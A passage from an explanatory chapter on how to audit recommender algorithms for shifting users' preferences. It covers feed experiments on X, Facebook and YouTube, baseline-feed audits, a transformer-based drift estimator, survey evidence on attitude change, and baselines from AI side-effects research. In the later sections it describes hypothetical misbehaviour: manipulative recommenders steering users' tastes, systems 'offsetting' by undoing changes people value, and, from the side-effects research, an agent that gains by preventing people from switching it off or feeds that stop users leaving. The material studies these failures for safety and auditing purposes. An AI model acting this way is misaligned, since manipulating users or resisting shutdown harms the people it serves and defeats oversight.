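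Switching the algorithm on and switching it off clearly did not have equal and opposite effects on the issues people prioritised or, less decisively, on their views of Zelensky. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance would seldom produce asymmetries that large. The evidence of asymmetry is weaker for the Trump investigations, where the effect of switching on could plausibly be as small as 0.8 points, about the size of the one-point fall after switching off. Engagement may also be symmetrical. It rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on (margin of error 0.03 to 0.25) and fell by 0.06 when it was switched off (from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01). So the algorithm might raise engagement only while it is running but still have a lasting effect on some opinions.

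Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and people who saw it began to follow conservative activists. After the algorithm was turned off, they kept following those accounts, so the posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. In Maya's invented example, suppose she follows ten more political accounts while using the algorithmic feed, and each posts ten times a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, 150 of its 245 daily posts are political, or 61%, up from 34% before she used the algorithmic feed.

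The two columns may also differ because they describe different people. The researchers could randomise the feed a person had during the study but not the one she had before it. The quarter of participants who started on the chronological feed had moved away from the default, so they may have been more interested in controlling what they saw, or more easily influenced by a feed they weren't used to. Many of them had probably used the algorithm before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. If so, the experiment measured the effect of renewed exposure. Nobody could have run the ideal experiment, which would assign feeds to people on the day they joined.

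Either way, the result is a problem for using the chronological feed as a baseline, because Maya has at least two versions of it. Compared with using the chronological feed from the day she joined, the algorithm's induced shift is 8 points. If she instead switches to the chronological feed after a year on the algorithm, her interest might stay at 50, and the shift would look like zero. Researchers who withdraw an algorithm and reverse the sign of the result assume that the algorithm's effect wears off once it stops.

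The X result also limits what we can conclude from the null result on Facebook and Instagram. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no detectable effect on opinions either. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that a platform's algorithm may have political effects even when removing it changes nothing. This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had such effects, since the platforms differ in their content and in what their owners want. X also changes from year to year, and the experiment there took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump.

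### Auditing against a baseline feed

An auditor may not need to know anything about people's opinions if checking their feeds is enough. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes that a platform's filtered feed for a user must be similar to her *baseline feed*, the content she would see without filtering. The baseline varies from user to user partly because, in the United States, free-speech protections and Section 230, a law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, make a single national standard of acceptable content very hard to enforce.

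They divide the available content into two pools. The first contains what the user has consented to see, such as posts by her friends and by the accounts and pages she follows. The second contains what the platform adds, such as advertisements and suggested posts. The default baseline feed is a random draw from the first pool. It combines the two baselines already discussed, choosing at random like Carroll's recommender but only from accounts the user has chosen. Because it draws posts at random rather than accounts, Maya's five busy political accounts would still supply about 34% of her feed.

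Cen and colleagues argue that the similarity of two feeds should depend on what they would lead people to decide. They consider two copies of the same user, one who sees the filtered feed and one who sees the baseline. Both then face the same decisions about where to eat, which shoes to buy and whom to vote for. The filtered feed is *decision-robust* if nobody could tell with confidence, from any set of their decisions, which copy had seen it. Cen and Shah (2021) originally used this measure in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* to compare feeds for two users who are identical except for one trait, such as sexual orientation.

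The auditor does not need to observe any decisions, because a feed can affect them only through the information it contains. It is enough to test whether the two feeds could have come from the same source. Similarly, if two coins are each flipped ten times and one lands heads six times and the other four, that is weak evidence that the coins differ. Two people who had each watched one coin would have little reason to act differently.

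The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a set of user profiles, which can be invented, so no real person's data is involved.
2. For each profile, the auditor runs the platform's filtering algorithm and the baseline algorithm and collects a feed of m posts from each. This needs only *black-box access*, meaning that the auditor can see what the algorithms produce but not how they work.
3. The auditor estimates the numbers that describe each feed, such as the average political lean of its posts and how widely they spread around it.
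4. If the two sets of estimates differ by more than a threshold for any profile, the platform fails.

When the two feeds are equally varied and lean is the only feature, the platform fails if

(difference in average lean)² / variance > (2/m) · χ²,

where χ² is a standard statistical cut-off that depends on how strict the auditor wants to be. In their simulations, Cen and colleagues used feeds of 30 posts and a 1% rate of false alarms, which makes the cut-off about 9.2 and the right-hand side about 0.61. If baseline posts average 0 on a scale where the standard deviation is 1, a filtered feed can average up to about 0.78 and still pass. In a feed at that limit, about 78% of posts would sit to the right of the baseline's centre, compared with half in the baseline itself.

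The audit allows this much slant because the sample is small. With 300 posts, the limit would be about 0.25. The audit treats a failure to detect a difference as similarity, so a short feed passes more easily than a long one with the same slant. Daily audits have the same weakness. A feed that averages 0.5 to the right would pass on most days, but an audit of a full year at 30 posts a day could detect a slant as small as 0.04. A user reads the whole year's posts, so if the effects of small daily differences add up, her preferences may change a lot under a feed that passes nearly every audit.

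Platforms would also want to know how much the audit reduces their reward, which can be revenue, engagement or anything else. Cen and colleagues define this loss as the most reward a platform could earn with any feed, minus the most it could earn with a feed that passes. They prove that the loss can be zero. The main condition is that some features of the content do not affect the reward. The platform can then keep the features that earn reward as they are and add variety in the others, which makes the filtered feed harder to tell from the baseline. Cen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives platforms a reason to show people more varied content. In their simulations, a little extra variety did help a feed pass, as long as its spread stayed close to the baseline's.

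The proof shows only that such conditions exist and gives little evidence about whether any real platform meets them. A platform that passes in this way also keeps everything about the feed that produces engagement. If those same features change preferences, the audit has done very little to protect people.

### Reference feeds that follow a user over time

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, build on the work of Cen and colleagues and change two of its assumptions. One is that each post is an independent draw, so order does not matter. Huleihel and Refael instead let each post depend on the one before it. Their auditor estimates how likely each kind of post is to follow every other kind in the *filtered feed* and in a *reference feed*, then compares the two.

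The order of videos can matter even when the overall mix is the same. Suppose two feeds each contain half dieting videos and half sport. In the reference feed, a dieting video is followed by another one half the time. In the filtered feed, this happens 90% of the time, so a user who sees one dieting video usually gets a long run of them. The feeds would look identical in an audit of only the overall mix, but Huleihel and Refael's measure would give a gap of 0.4, the difference between 90% and 50%.

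Huleihel and Refael's second change is to average the gap over all users. Cen and colleagues require the platform to pass for every profile, which Huleihel and Refael describe as protecting the "most gullible" user. They give three reasons for averaging instead. Anyone can create fake accounts that behave like extremely gullible users and trigger violations. A hypothetical gullible user may be unrealistic and cause constant false alarms. And the strict version would flag a violation as soon as the most gullible user's opinion changed slightly, so the platform could not let anyone's opinions change gradually.

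The last reason matters for natural drift, since a test with no tolerance would treat ordinary changes of mind as violations. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 990 users have a gap of 0.02 and ten have the largest possible gap of 1, the average is about 0.03, and a platform could pass while completely replacing the feeds of those ten. An auditor worried about a vulnerable minority would want to report both the average and the largest gap.

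Huleihel and Refael suggest using as the reference the feed the platform would choose if it considered only the user's benefit, rather than a random or chronological feed. This is only one example, since their method works with any fixed reference feed. Unlike the other baselines, this feed requires somebody to define what benefits the user, and if that person uses clicks as the measure, the reference feed will look much like the engagement-maximising feed it is supposed to check.

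| Baseline feed | Where the posts come from | How it selects them | What gets more space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommender | The whole catalogue | At random | Whatever people upload most |
| Chronological feed | Accounts the user follows | Newest first | Accounts that post often, and recently |
| Cen and colleagues' default | Content the user has consented to see | At random | Accounts that post often |
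| Huleihel and Refael's example | Anything the platform could show | By estimated benefit to the user | Whatever the measure of benefit rewards |

The method also needs a lot of data. The auditor has to watch each feed long enough to see every kind of item many times, so rare content makes the audit take longer. The auditor also needs both feeds for every user in the sample, which Huleihel and Refael acknowledge may be hard to get. But continuous monitoring makes it harder for a platform to behave well only on the day of the test.

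### Comparing feeds instead of preferences

Comparing feeds avoids what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, because an auditor can run two algorithms on the same profile at the same moment and see both results. The auditor doesn't need a control group, or a choice model that infers preferences from clicks. The auditor also doesn't have to wait for anyone's preferences to change, so a regulator could test a new algorithm before the platform releases it. This is a large advantage for enforcement, because it's much harder for a company to dispute what was in its feed than whether the feed changed people's minds.

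An auditor who compares only the feeds can't tell whether they changed people's preferences, because feeds can differ a great deal without measurably affecting people. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed had a substantially different mix of political content, but attitudes didn't detectably change. On X, the two feeds differed in the same ways for everyone, but only people who switched to the algorithmic feed changed their views. An auditor could have failed both platforms by comparing feeds, but would have passed both by comparing opinions after switching the algorithm off.

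A feed can also stay close to the baseline and still change people. Cen and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys conspiracy theories. Her baseline feed contains them, so a filtered feed full of them would pass their test. This follows from their decision to respect users' choices, and they recommend additional rules for outcomes that everyone agrees are bad. But if repeated exposure strengthens the user's beliefs, both feeds will push her in the same direction, and the comparison will show no influence.

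The X experiment points to a more general version of this problem. People who saw the algorithmic feed later followed new activist accounts. Under the rule proposed by Cen and colleagues, posts from those accounts then count as content the user has consented to see. After Maya had used the algorithmic feed, her baseline feed would be 61% political, and a filtered feed with the same share would appear to match her wishes exactly. The more an algorithm changes whom people follow, the closer their baseline feeds will come to what it was already showing them.

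An auditor could avoid this by building the baseline feed from the accounts Maya followed when she joined, so the algorithm could not have influenced the baseline through her follows. But this feed would also leave out every account she found through a friend, a book or a new job. The audit would then attribute her own discoveries to the platform, as it did with her preferences under the frozen baseline. To separate her discoveries from the platform's influence, the auditor would need to know which accounts she would have followed without the algorithm, which her feeds don't show.

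## Predicting how a person would have changed anyway

An auditor can't observe what Maya would have come to like without the personalised feed, but may be able to predict it. The platform holds records of many people who saw different slates and made different choices. If an auditor can learn from those records how tastes usually respond to slates, they could estimate how Maya's would have responded to slates she never saw. Carroll and colleagues built an estimator of this kind in their 2022 paper. Most earlier simulations used hand-written rules, such as the mere-exposure rule. Carroll and colleagues instead train a model on the records to learn how preferences change, and fix only the choice model in advance.

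### Inferring preferences from choices

The estimator assumes that each person has an internal state, zₜ, which contains everything about her that matters for her future behaviour, including her current preferences uₜ and, for example, her expectations about what the feed will show next. Each slate moves her to a new state that depends on the old state and the slate. The state is hidden because the records contain only slates and choices, so this is a hidden Markov model.

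If researchers knew exactly how the state changes, they could use standard formulas to calculate the probability of each possible state from a person's record. Carroll and colleagues call this calculation the oracle and use it as a benchmark, since no method could do better with the same records. To approximate the oracle without that knowledge, they train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have at the next step.

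The records contain no true preferences to check the belief against. Carroll and colleagues therefore combine the belief with the choice model to predict the person's next choice, and compare that prediction with what she chose:

P(choice) = Σᵤ P(choice | u, slate) · P(u | history).

Suppose there are only two kinds of reader. A politics fan values politics at 1 and sport at 0, and a sport fan values them the other way round. With β at 1 and a slate that is half politics and half sport, a politics fan picks politics 73% of the time and a sport fan 27%. If the transformer gives a 90% probability that a reader is a politics fan, the predicted chance that she picks politics is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68%. Training adjusts the transformer to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made, across all the records.

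The choice model also determines how much one click should change the belief. If this reader picks sport, the probability that she is a sport fan should rise from 10% to only 23%, because the click may be a slip. If the researchers assume a β of 4 instead, it should rise to 86%, because a politics fan who follows her tastes that closely would almost never pick sport.

### Simulating a different feed

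Once the transformer is trained, an auditor can use it to simulate a person's future under a feed she has never used. Carroll and colleagues' Algorithm 1 works like this:

1. The transformer takes the person's history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new policy picks the next slate.
3. The choice model turns the belief and the slate into a probability for each item, and the algorithm draws one item at random using those probabilities.
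4. The algorithm adds the slate and the simulated choice to the history, as if they had happened, and returns to step 1 until it reaches the date of interest.
5. It repeats the whole run many times and averages the beliefs at each date.

Repeated runs are necessary because each run is only one possible future. In one run Maya happens to click on a cookery video in the first week and the feed shows her more of them, while in another she never sees one. Given an empty history, the algorithm predicts how a typical new user would change. Carroll and colleagues use this method, with the random recommender as the new policy, to estimate natural preference shifts for a whole population.

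Algorithm 1 starts from an existing user's current preferences, so it takes another method to estimate how her preferences would have developed if she had used the random recommender from the beginning.

### Turning back time

Carroll and colleagues use two more networks for this task, which they describe as turning back time. One estimates the preferences a person had when she joined. They train it by hiding each person's first choice and having the network predict it from her later ones. They then correct the estimate using the first choice. If Maya's later clicks suggest a 60% chance that she was a politics fan at the start, and her first click on an even slate was on politics, the probability rises to 80% when β is 1.

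The other network also predicts a person's choices step by step, but it takes the estimate of her initial preferences as an additional input. Carroll and colleagues train it to reconstruct people's histories under the feeds they actually had. Algorithm 2 then runs Algorithm 1 from the first day, using this network and the alternative policy. The data never include the same person under two feeds, so the method never trains on a true counterfactual. It relies on the network having learned how people with similar initial preferences respond to different slates.

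The method recovers a person's initial preferences but not the rest of her internal state. Suppose two new users have identical tastes, but one expects the feed to be full of sport and the other doesn't. Their preferences may change differently, but the method would make the same prediction for both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates less accurate. The later record may also contain little information about initial preferences. If a feed had moved all its users to the same taste, their recent clicks would look alike wherever they had started.

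### The test on simulated users

To check an estimate of someone's preferences, researchers need to know her true preferences, which is only possible with simulated people. Carroll and colleagues therefore simulated users, representing both their preferences and the items as points on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and her preferences. An item in the same direction as her preferences is worth 1, one at a right angle is worth 0, and one directly opposite is worth −1.

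Users start near 130 degrees on the circle, with a typical spread of 20 degrees. Their choices follow their preferences more closely at 80 degrees, where β is 1, and at 270 degrees, where β is 4, than at neighbouring points. Both points attract users, because people who choose more predictably get more out of their feeds. At every step, users tend to move towards preferences that would make the content they expect to see more rewarding, but they judge that content 90% by their current preferences and 10% by the new ones.

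Under the random recommender, most users' preferences drifted towards 80 degrees. The long-horizon recommender pushed them to 270 degrees, almost the opposite direction. An item at 270 degrees is worth about −0.98 to someone at 80, which is why the content the long-horizon recommender promoted would have been worth so little to users under their baseline preferences.

Carroll and colleagues trained the networks on 7,500 histories of 10 steps each and tested them on another 2,500. For half of the 10,000 histories, the recommender chose at random from 72 types of slate, each concentrated on one kind of content. For the other half, it showed the random recommender's uniform slate 80% of the time and one of the 72 types otherwise. If it drew each slate independently, about one in ten of the histories in this second half (0.8¹⁰), or around 500, contain only uniform slates and are complete examples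 of the baseline that the estimator had to predict. Carroll and colleagues made the data resemble the baseline on purpose, to represent a platform that had already used something close to it, but this makes the test easier.

On the 2,500 held-back histories, the transformer predicted preferences at the next step about as well as the oracle did. It also did well at the population level. When the researchers simulated 1,000 new users with a random recommender, the new users' preferences spread and drifted much like those of the 1,000 "real" users in the simulation. Estimates of how particular users would have developed from the beginning were somewhat less accurate. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to using approximate estimates of initial preferences and to predicting the effects of a different policy from the one that produced the data. Because their random recommender always showed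 the same slate, they could estimate each user's development by training a network to output the baseline preferences directly, without running Algorithm 2 in full.

A harder test is to estimate how far a new, manipulative recommender moves people from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues trained one long-horizon recommender on the simulated users themselves and another on the learned model's imitations of them. The table compares how far each recommender truly moved users from two baselines with the learned model's estimate.

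| Recommender trained on | Distance from random baseline: true | Estimated | Distance from initial preferences: true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True simulated users | 8.58 | 3.53 | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| Imitation users | 8.23 | 5.01 | 7.64 | 7.29 |

The estimates are too low in all four comparisons, and in the worst case the estimate was only about 40% of the true distance. An auditor who had set a limit of 4 would have passed a recommender whose true distance from the baseline was more than twice that. The estimates are probably low because the long-horizon recommenders steered users into histories unlike those in the training data. They still put the systems in the right order, since recommenders trained to stay close to the baseline came out as closer to it. On this evidence, the estimator is more useful for ranking recommenders by how much they shift preferences than for measuring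 the size of the shift.

### What the estimator needs

The most important requirement is a correct choice model. Carroll and colleagues tested what happens without one by giving the estimator the wrong values of β around the circle. Its predictions stayed close to the oracle's but got worse as the values became more wrong. The wrong model also predicted held-back choices less well. Because choices, unlike preferences, are observable, an auditor could try several choice models on real data and keep the one that predicts choices best.

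Some mistakes can't be detected this way. Suppose a politics fan starts scrolling while she watches television and picks more carelessly, so that her β falls from 1 to 0.5. On an even slate she now picks politics 62% of the time instead of 73%. An estimator that assumes β is still 1 would estimate that she values politics half as much as before. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so click data from such slates can't distinguish them. This problem couldn't arise in the simulation, because every preference vector had the same length and only its direction could change.

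A second requirement is that choices reveal preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about people's preferences can produce the same choice probabilities, so the data can't show which is correct. Suppose half the people with a certain history are devoted to politics and the other half to sport. Given a slate split evenly between the two, half of them will pick politics, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. But a feed full of politics might win over indifferent readers and have little effect on devoted sport fans, so the two beliefs can lead to different predictions. Longer histories help, since devoted fans keep making the same choice.

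In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only beliefs made of a few smooth humps around the circle. Their simulated users' initial preferences also formed one smooth hump around 130 degrees, which may have helped. Real people's tastes may not be distributed so simply.

The estimator also needs data from past policies varied enough that some resemble the baseline. Carroll and colleagues expect that real data would usually come from many different policies. But a platform that has always tried to maximise engagement may have tried many policies without ever showing anyone a random feed. It could fix this by giving random slates to a small group of users. That group's average change would already estimate the average baseline without a transformer, so the estimator would mainly add predictions for individuals such as Maya.

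Even an estimator that met all these conditions could predict only the drift that its records contain. If it were trained on records from a quiet year, it would predict that year's drift for an election year, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the feed. The method can estimate baselines in which people use another feed, but not the no-use baseline, because people who have left the platform leave no record of slates or choices.

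Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. They designed it to work with the slates and choices that real platforms record, but they expect that real people would require much more data, and more varied data, because their preferences also depend on beliefs unrelated to the feed. Researchers using real logs could check the method's predictions of choices, but not its estimates of preferences, because the logs don't record people's true preferences.

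### Bots that copy real viewers

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) kept the recommender and replaced the person, the reverse of Algorithm 1. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which the market research company Nielsen had collected between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two histories came from people who watched mostly centrist news, and 93 came from people who watched varying amounts of far-right content, a group that made up about 1% of all histories.

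For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always clicked the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked a random video from the sidebar, and the last picked a random video from the homepage.

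Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, on a scale where 0 is the centre and the standard deviation is 0.08. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people did. In a regression that controlled for earlier viewing, the gap was 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, or between a fifth and three-fifths of a standard deviation. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos in the first phase, and it didn't grow or shrink over the 60 videos. The results were similar for far-left viewers, and when bots subscribed to the channels that the most far-right viewers had watched most.

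They call the gap the user's preference and conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations, followed passively, led people to more extreme videos than they were already choosing. It is weaker evidence about what people would have preferred without YouTube's recommender, because the real viewers had used YouTube with recommendations all along, and YouTube had probably suggested some of the 60 videos in the second phase.

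Suppose half of the next 60 videos Maya watches are political, compared with 35% of those watched by a bot that follows the recommendations. The 15-point gap would count as Maya's own preference. But if a year of recommendations had raised her interest in politics from 20 to 50, the recommender would have partly caused that preference. A bot can't become more interested in politics, so an experiment with bots can measure what a recommender shows but not how people change when they see it.

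In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a person's tastes change. Bots first copied a far-right viewer for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to copying a centrist. After about 30 videos, the sidebar's suggestions were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get, however long the far-right phase had been. The homepage took longer to adjust and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. The average political lean of its suggestions also fell more slowly for bots with the longer history. If Maya's interest in politics would have faded after an election, a homepage like this would keep showing her political videos for a while after she lost interest, which might slow the change that the baseline is supposed to capture.

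The results apply to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the spread of what it calls borderline content. The bots watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, which compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this altered the recommendations much, but they couldn't rule it out.

### How noise can look like drift

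Researchers can also study natural drift by asking the same people the same questions year after year without intervening. But people's answers change even when their opinions don't, because they misread a question, tick the wrong box, or are in a bad mood.

Suppose 1,000 people's interest in politics stays the same for a year, and surveys at the start and end each measure it with a typical error of 10 points. A person's two scores will typically differ by about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)). If an auditor averages the sizes of these differences, ignoring direction, the result will be about 11 points, although nobody has changed. Averaging the differences with their signs mostly solves this, because upward and downward errors cancel out, and the average would typically be within half a point of zero. A control group also helps, since it would show the same 11-point average. But neither method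 helps an auditor decide whether a particular person has changed.

Choosing people by their scores creates another false trend. Suppose people's true interest in politics averages 30 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the survey's error also has a standard deviation of 10. People who score 50 on the first survey will have an average true interest of 40, because many of them scored high by luck. If their true interest doesn't change, they will average 40 on the next survey and appear to have lost interest. An auditor who studied only the users with the highest scores could therefore see their interest fall even if the feed had no effect on them, or miss an increase that the feed caused.

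What separates noise from drift is time. If errors are independent, two surveys a year apart will differ because of noise by as much as two surveys four years apart, but drift accumulates. If the error has a standard deviation of σ and true interest takes independent random steps with a standard deviation of τ each year, the variance of the difference between two surveys g years apart is

2σ² + gτ².

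With σ at 10 and τ at 3, the typical difference between two surveys is 14.5 points after one year and 15.4 after four. People's true interest has typically moved 6 points after four years, but this adds only about a point to the 14.1 that noise alone would produce. Researchers need at least three surveys to detect drift of this kind.

### How much adults' attitudes change

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of why people's answers to survey questions change. It uses answers to 183 questions about attitudes and habits from American adults who each gave the General Social Survey three interviews, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. In the *active updating* account, people revise their previous view and keep the revised view until something else changes it. In the *settled dispositions* account, each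 person's answers vary around a stable tendency without changing it.

The two accounts imply different predictions for the third interview. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, the first answer is as good a guide as the second. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted

third answer = a + b[φ · second answer + (1 − φ) · first answer],

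where a and b are constants that the regression estimates. A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers are equally informative, and a φ near 1 means that changes last.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant because of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all noise, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept their new answer at the third interview, because the first and second answers were equally likely to be the odd one out. In fact, 147 people kept it. Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

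This figure is probably too low. If some people had made a lasting change of mind, half of them would already be included in the 129 expected from noise. The best-fitting number of lasting changes is about 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimate lasting change at under 1% for most questions and under 5% for all of them, so doubling their figures would still leave lasting change rare for most questions.

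The exceptions can help in choosing a baseline. People's views on gay rights changed lastingly while leading politicians were changing theirs. For confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, φ was 0.95 in the panel that spanned the change of president between the 2008 and 2010 interviews, but 0.57 in a later panel when the president stayed the same. People under 30 changed more than older people on a minority of questions, including their general political views. Changes also lasted longer in habits that other people or objects support, such as going to church, joining a party or owning a gun.

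In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same questions using all three answers, not just how well the first two predict the third. They treated each question in each of the survey's three panels as a separate case. Of the 536 cases, the settled account fitted better in 71%, the updating account fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating account fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about going to bars, having a gun at home and reading a newspaper. Newspaper reading is closer to what a recommender deals with than most of the survey's topics are, so the content people choose may drift more than their political opinions do.

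Both methods can miss some kinds of change. Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, which makes lasting change look rarer than it is. If everyone moved in the same direction by the same amount, as they would if a platform had the same effect on all its users, the constant a would absorb the movement and φ would not reflect it.

Later research suggests that "settled" is too strong a word. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that the evidence for stability came from panels that ran for only a few years, while longer panels had found changes after major life events. Lersch's meta-analysis found strong evidence that people continue to undergo lasting changes throughout life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for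 Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether adults change instead of how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, it reports that change is common but generally small, and less common among American college graduates than among other Americans.

For political attitudes over a year or two, an adult's usual answer is a reasonable prediction of what she would have said anyway. An auditor should estimate it from several earlier surveys, because a single survey is too noisy. If Maya's interest in politics had measured 12, 27 and 21 in the years before she joined, their average of 20 would be a safer baseline than the most recent score, and safer still than the first score the platform recorded. For a longer period or a younger user, the auditor would have to add an estimate of drift, but these surveys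 include only people aged 18 and over.

The surveys don't show how people would change without media or technology. Many participants probably joined Facebook and bought their first smartphones between 2006 and 2014, and the small changes measured include any lasting effect of these on their opinions. The surveys are still useful for judging the size of the effects in the feed experiments. On X, switching on the algorithm for seven weeks raised the share of people who prioritized issues important to Republicans by 4.7 percentage points. That is more than the share of people who lastingly change their minds on most survey questions in two years. However, some of the effect on X may have been temporary, and the General Social Survey methods are designed to exclude temporary changes.

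## When the comparison begins

A baseline needs a policy, such as no feed or a random feed, and a date on which it splits from what happened. Changing the date can change the result as much as changing the feed. Carroll and colleagues' Algorithm 1 splits the paths today, while Algorithm 2 splits them on the day the person joined. The Facebook experiments split them after people had used the platform for years.

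Researchers have studied the choice of baseline most closely for AI agents that cause side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room. Carroll and colleagues say their notion of safe shifts corresponds to the choice of baseline in that research.

### Three baselines from side-effects research

Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

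task reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far apart the two states are and λ sets how heavily the difference counts. They compare three baseline states:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the robot began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the robot had done nothing since the beginning.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the robot had behaved as it did until the last step and then done nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this one.

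For preferences, the starting-state baseline is the frozen baseline u₀. The other two need a meaning for "doing nothing", which could be no feed, a random feed or a chronological feed. With no feed as the default, Maya's invented numbers after a year look like this:

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Value | Gap from her actual 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Her interest on the day she joined | 20 | 30 |
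| Inaction | Her interest today if she had never had the feed | 30 | 20 |
| Stepwise inaction | Her interest today if the feed had stopped yesterday | 49.9 | 0.1 |

Turner and colleagues note that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world came to be usefully arranged. For Maya, the starting-state baseline protects the tastes she had when she began using the feed, and the inaction baseline protects the tastes she would have developed without it. The stepwise baseline protects the tastes she has now, on the assumption that she and the people around her have adjusted to them.

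The starting-state baseline can give a system a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a hungry customer. A robot penalized for departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, that state can't be restored. Similarly, if an election raised Maya's interest in politics by 10 points, a recommender with this penalty could reduce it by hiding political content until her interest fell again. The other two baselines avoid this problem because the election also happens on the baseline path.

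### Undoing changes that people value

The inaction baseline creates a different problem. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The robot does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

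Suppose an app introduces a woman to running and earns a commission when she buys shoes. Her interest in running is now 60, and would have been 20 had she never used the app. She has joined a club and is glad she did. If the penalty is one unit a day for each point of difference, the app loses 40 units a day, or 12,000 over the next 300 days. If it instead spends 40 days putting her off running, lowering her interest by one point a day, it loses only 780. Unless her interest brings in enough further revenue, the app does better by taking away something she values.

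Under the stepwise baseline, the app incurs a total penalty of 40 units while her interest in running grows. After that it incurs no penalty, provided her interest would last without the app. Putting her off running would add another 40 units, so the app has no reason to do so.

But people sometimes want a system to undo its effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase, so it should close the door. Whether a system should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the goal. If the running app had also made the woman anxious about her weight, she would probably want it to reverse that change and leave her love of running alone. Neither baseline distinguishes the two changes, because the inaction baseline rewards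 undoing both and the stepwise baseline rewards undoing neither.

The 2020 paper keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for every step on which the goal remains achieved. A robot rewarded for each moment the vase is intact has no reason to break it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a large enough reward could lead the agent to ignore other harm, that many tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain by preventing people from switching it off. All three objections apply to recommenders. A language app could earn a reward for every day a learner still enjoys Spanish films, but an entertainment feed has no such goal, and a feed with a daily reward would gain by stopping people from leaving.

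*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) suggests another option, restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. This works only if rewards are rare. If a feed is rewarded for every click, its baseline restarts at every click and is almost the same as the stepwise baseline.

### Small changes that add up

The stepwise baseline leaves out changes that have already happened. Suppose a feed raises a person's interest in politics by 1 point a day, starting from 0, and her interest would not change on a day without the feed. An auditor flags any gap of more than 2 points between her interest and the baseline.

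| Day | Her interest | Gap, branching at the previous day | Gap, branching at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 (flagged) |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

With the stepwise baseline, the auditor finds a gap of 1 point every day and never flags the feed, although it has moved her from one end of the scale to the other. With a baseline that branches at first use, the auditor flags it on day 3. A stricter daily limit doesn't fix this, because under a limit of 0.5 the feed could still shift her by 0.4 points a day, or 40 points in 100 days.

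The flag on day 3 assumes perfect measurement. With the 10-point survey error used earlier, an auditor following one person would need about a month to clearly detect a drift of 1 point a day. A daily gap of 1 point would never stand out.

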